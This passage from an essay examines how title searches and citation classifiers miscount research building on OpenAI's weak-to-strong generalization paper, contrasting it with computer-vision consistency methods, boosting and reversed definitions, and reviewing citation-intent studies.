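These percentages describe 17 papers chosen partly because they are hard to classify, so they are weak evidence about the literature as a whole. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites at least 16 other papers with some form of "weak-to-strong" in their titles, none of which is in the table. Judging by their titles, all 16 are about OpenAI's topic and none presents a decoding method. If all of them passed the training rule, adding them would raise the precision of the title search from 50% to 79%. That figure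 is probably too high, because several of the papers seem to be mainly theoretical and may not pass.

The training rule also handles theoretical work poorly. A paper that proves something about OpenAI's procedure clearly builds on it, even if the researchers train no model.

### The phrase in computer vision

"Weak-to-strong" already had a technical meaning in image research. *Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Consistency in Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation* (2022) appeared more than a year before OpenAI's paper. Semantic segmentation assigns every pixel of an image to a category, such as "road" or "tree". Labelling pixels by hand is slow, so researchers also train models on unlabelled images.

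In this usage, "weak" and "strong" describe how much the software alters an image. *Harnessing Group-Oriented Consistency Constraints for Semi-Supervised Semantic Segmentation in CdZnTe Semiconductors* (2025) explains the procedure. The software makes a weakly altered copy of an unlabelled image, for instance by cropping or flipping it, and a strongly altered one, for instance by blurring it or changing its colours. The model's prediction for the first copy then serves as the training target for the second. For each pixel, the loss is

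$$\mathbb{1}\left(\max p^{w}\ge\tau\right)\;\ell\left(p^{s},\,p^{w}\right)$$

where *p^w* and *p^s* are the predictions for the weakly and strongly altered copies, and ℓ measures how far apart they are. The first factor is 1 if the model's confidence in its prediction for the weakly altered copy reaches a threshold τ, and 0 otherwise, so uncertain predictions have no effect.

The "weak" predictions here are more reliable than the "strong" ones they supervise, because a weakly altered image is easier to interpret. The weak side was the less reliable one in OpenAI's experiment, but a hurried reader could mistake this for the same design because "weak" supervises "strong" in both.

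A date filter does not remove these papers. *Mind the Context* (2024), a paper on medical images with "weak-to-strong consistency" in its full title, appeared ten months after OpenAI's paper. Searching for "weak-to-strong generalization" instead would exclude it, but would also exclude most of the decoding papers.

A count that excludes all computer vision papers would miss some that do follow the template. In *Generalizable Video Quality Assessment via Weak-to-Strong Learning*, Cao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained models to predict how people would rate the quality of a video. They used five existing rating models as weak supervisors. The student, a larger model that handles both images and text, learned from the supervisors' scores for unlabelled videos from sites such as YouTube and TikTok.

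Cao and colleagues measured how well each model's ranking of videos matched people's ratings, with 1 as a perfect match. On unfamiliar kinds of video, a supervisor called FAST-VQA scored 0.486, and a student trained on its scores for 27,000 videos reached 0.543. The same kind of student scored 0.577 after training on a human-labelled dataset of similar size. By OpenAI's formula, the PGR is about 63%, but this is a rough figure because the human-labelled dataset contained different videos.

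Across the five supervisors, students improved by an average of 6.05% on unfamiliar videos and roughly matched their supervisors on familiar kinds. Cao and colleagues cite the weak-to-strong literature, train a strong model on weak labels and compare it with both ends of the scale, so the verdict is *template borrowed*. But they have a different purpose, which is to avoid the cost of human ratings, and they note that their "weak" models were among the best available.

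### Weak learners from the 1990s

The "weak learners" in boosting are another source of confusion. Boosting usually combines them to form the "strong" result, whereas OpenAI's strong student is a separate model that was more capable from the start.

*EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2025) uses both meanings in one method. It adapts the boosting algorithm AdaBoost to language models. Each new weak model trains mostly on the tokens that earlier ones got wrong, and the weak models then vote on each token of an answer. A larger student then trains on these answers as labels.

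On a set of school science questions, one 3-billion-parameter model scored 54.0% and the combination scored 57.0%. A 7-billion-parameter student trained on the combination's answers reached 58.7%, against a ceiling of 59.4%. The PGR is about 87% if the baseline is the single weak model's score, and about 71% if it is the combination's. Unlike OpenAI's student, this one also trained on some correct labels.

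A keyword search cannot distinguish boosting, in which a combination of models outperforms its members, from weak-to-strong generalization in OpenAI's sense, which requires the student to outperform the combination.

### What a title search misses

A search can miss papers because of spelling alone. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* prints three of the 16 titles in its reference list with "weak to strong" unhyphenated. Three more replace "generalization" with another word, such as "reasoning". Some search tools ignore hyphens, but in one that doesn't, an exact search for "weak-to-strong generalization" would find only ten of the 16.

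*Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), one of the unhyphenated titles, criticises the procedure that Burns and colleagues used. In its theoretical framework, fine-tuning on weak labels does not give a *consistent* estimate, meaning one that approaches the correct answer as the amount of data grows.

*Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a second paper on the limits of the effect, does not have the phrase in its title, but its section on weak-to-strong generalization covers large models trained to imitate smaller ones. The large student did better than its teacher only when it was trained on a limited amount of the teacher's output. With enough output, its error rose again until it matched the teacher's. Someone who searched titles for the exact phrase would miss both papers and could come away with too favourable a view of the method.

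Goel and colleagues followed the template more closely. They paired four weak models with three strong ones and trained all 12 pairs on 15 of OpenAI's language tasks, using OpenAI's confidence loss. Their paper's title is about AI oversight and similarity between models, so it doesn't show that they ran this experiment.

Title changes also complicate the counts. Ji and colleagues had dropped "weak-to-strong correction" from the title of *Aligner* by late 2024, but Agrawal and colleagues still list it under the old title in a paper from May 2025. A search of reference lists can therefore find the label on papers that no longer have it in their titles, and software that matches references by title may count one paper as two.

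### A definition turned around

Definitions of the term drift too, so sorting the literature by each paper's definition can also go wrong. Jukić (2025) reverses the usual roles in *Improving Data and Parameter Efficiency of Neural Language Models Using Representation Analysis*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Zagreb, writing that in weak-to-strong generalization "a weaker learner improves by leveraging imperfect supervision from a stronger source".

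The reversed definition does fit the method in the thesis. The teacher and student are the same language model, but only the teacher's prompt includes worked examples. The student learns to reproduce the teacher's answers through a small set of added weights. It starts out weaker than the teacher. On one test of logical inference, Llama 3 scored 62.3% without examples and 75.1% with 16.

After training, the student did better than the teacher's method. On the thesis's nine test sets, the best version of Jukić's method beat ordinary prompting with 16 examples by 2.6 to 11.9 points for Llama 3. Jukić keeps the half of OpenAI's idea in which a student overtakes its teacher, but reverses the other half. The thesis would be counted in a search for the term but would fail the roles test, because no weaker model supervises a stronger one.

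### Sorting citations by purpose

Researchers who study citations have looked for ways to separate important references from passing ones. In *Identifying Meaningful Citations*, Valenzuela, Ha and Etzioni (2015) labelled 465 citations between papers on language processing using a four-point scale:

| Score | Reason for the citation | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Related work | Incidental |
| 1 | Comparison | Incidental |
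| 2 | Using the work | Important |
| 3 | Extending the work | Important |

Only 14.6% of the citations were important. *What Do Citation Counts Measure?* (2019), a review of research on citations, likewise puts the share at under about 15% across the studies it compares. Valenzuela and colleagues also trained a classifier on features such as how often a paper mentions the cited work and in which sections. At a recall of 90%, its precision was 65%, so it would find about 61 of the roughly 68 important citations and wrongly flag about 33 incidental ones.

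The academic search engine Semantic Scholar bases its "Highly Influential Citations" measure on this work, according to *An Analysis of the Impact of Gold Open Access Publications* (2024). Anyone can therefore get a filtered citation count for OpenAI's paper without reading the citing papers.

The classifier's original accuracy was hard to reproduce. *Incidental or influential?* (Pride and Knoth, 2017) retested its 12 features on the same data and kept only three. Some of the others could not be reproduced, and two more showed no significant link with the human labels. With the three features, precision at 90% recall was 23%, so about three of every four flagged citations were incidental. This is not a full test of the original, because a version with so few features was bound to do worse. The paper did confirm that the number of times a paper mentions a work is a useful sign of influence.

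For the weak-to-strong papers, even that sign can mislead. Zhou and colleagues cite OpenAI's paper at least three times, in the introduction, method section and closing discussion, although they took no procedure from it. Ji and colleagues cite it only once in the main text of the published *Aligner* paper, but their appendix contains one of the closest approaches to the template. A classifier that relied on the number and position of citations could easily rank the two papers in the wrong order.

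The four-point scale also has no score for adopting another paper's aim, the kind of influence that matters most here. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* cites OpenAI for the founding result and for two baselines, which score 0 and 1. Both scores mean "incidental", yet the whole project depends on OpenAI's idea. Even a perfect classifier would get this case wrong, because adopting an aim doesn't count as using or extending a method.

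### Classifying intent with language models

Other classification schemes come closer. ACL-ARC, a set of about 2,000 labelled citations, has six categories: background, motivation, uses, extends, compares or contrasts, and future work. "Motivation" would cover many cases of *idea borrowed*. SciCite, a set of about 11,000 labelled citations, has only three categories, which are background, method and comparison of results.

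Researchers usually report accuracy on these sets as an F1 score, which combines precision and recall:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

A search of the current titles in the table of 17 papers has a precision of 50% and a recall of 67%, which gives an F1 of 0.57.

*Can LLMs Predict Citation Intent?* (Koloveas, Chatzopoulos and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 open language models by giving them instructions and, in most cases, a few examples. The best F1 scores were about 0.78 on SciCite and 0.65 on ACL-ARC, so ACL-ARC, which has the more useful categories, was harder to classify.

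A later comparison, Bezerra and Amancio's *Does an LLM Need the Citation Sentence?* (2026), found that prompting still did worse than training a specialised model. Small models trained on labelled citations reached macro-F1 scores of 0.85 on SciCite and 0.70 on ACL-ARC, while the best prompts reached 0.76 and 0.62. The eight prompted language models were all open and had between 8 and 20 billion parameters, so the much larger commercial models of 2026 may do better. The ACL-ARC comparison also used only 92 citations.

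Bezerra and Amancio also tried giving the models only abstracts or lists of authors, without the sentence that contains the citation. This lowered accuracy for all eight models on both sets. A database of titles, abstracts and reference lists is therefore a poor basis for judging why one paper cites another. Classifying citations also can't help with papers such as the one on jailbreaking, where there is no citation to classify.

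Reading the papers is better when there are only a few dozen. When two experts labelled some of the same citations for Valenzuela and colleagues, they agreed 93.9% of the time on whether a citation was important and 83.6% of the time on its exact score. Software is more useful for a first pass through hundreds of citing papers, as long as someone checks the cases it marks as incidental.

### Where surveys and reading lists draw the line

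Surveys disagree on what counts as weak-to-strong. *AI Alignment* and *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* use OpenAI's definition, while *What is the Role of Small Models in the LLM Era* also includes methods in which a small model helps a large one at run time. The wider definition suits a survey about the uses of small models, whose readers may not care whether the large model's weights change.

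In their review of related work, Agrawal and colleagues group papers by purpose. They count *Aligner* as weak-to-strong, along with two papers that a title search for the phrase would miss. One is about training on easy problems to solve hard ones, and the other is about training on large amounts of data that a weaker model can generate with little compute. They cite none of the papers on jailbreaking, search or extrapolation that a title search would find.

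Reading lists for people who follow AI safety can use the label more loosely. An issue of a newsletter on safety papers, *'Aligner', Debate, and the Unknowable*, introduces *Aligner* as "a new form of Weak-to-Strong", using the paper's original title and abstract. This wording treats "weak-to-strong" as a family of methods that researchers can add to. A reader who first met the term there would have no reason to expect it to involve a weak model's labels, a trained student and a ceiling.

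### When a broad count is right

Someone studying how technical language spreads could count most of these errors as correct results. If the question is how far the *phrase* spread after December 2023, the search should find the jailbreaking and extrapolation papers, whether or not anyone trained a strong model. Precision would then be much higher than 50%, because those papers would count as relevant.

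This is a fair reply, and it changes which data to use. Original titles are better than current ones for this purpose, since they include papers that chose the label and later dropped it. Abstracts and method names matter as well. Counting every appearance would still be too broad, because it would include the image-segmentation papers, whose phrase was in use before OpenAI's paper and has a separate history.

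A broad search also makes sense for someone looking for ways to improve a strong model with a weak one. For that reader, missing a useful method is worse than skimming a few irrelevant abstracts. But the broad count is misleading when someone presents it as the number of studies that tested or built on OpenAI's result. In the table of 17 papers, that number would be 12 or 14, although only five use the template.
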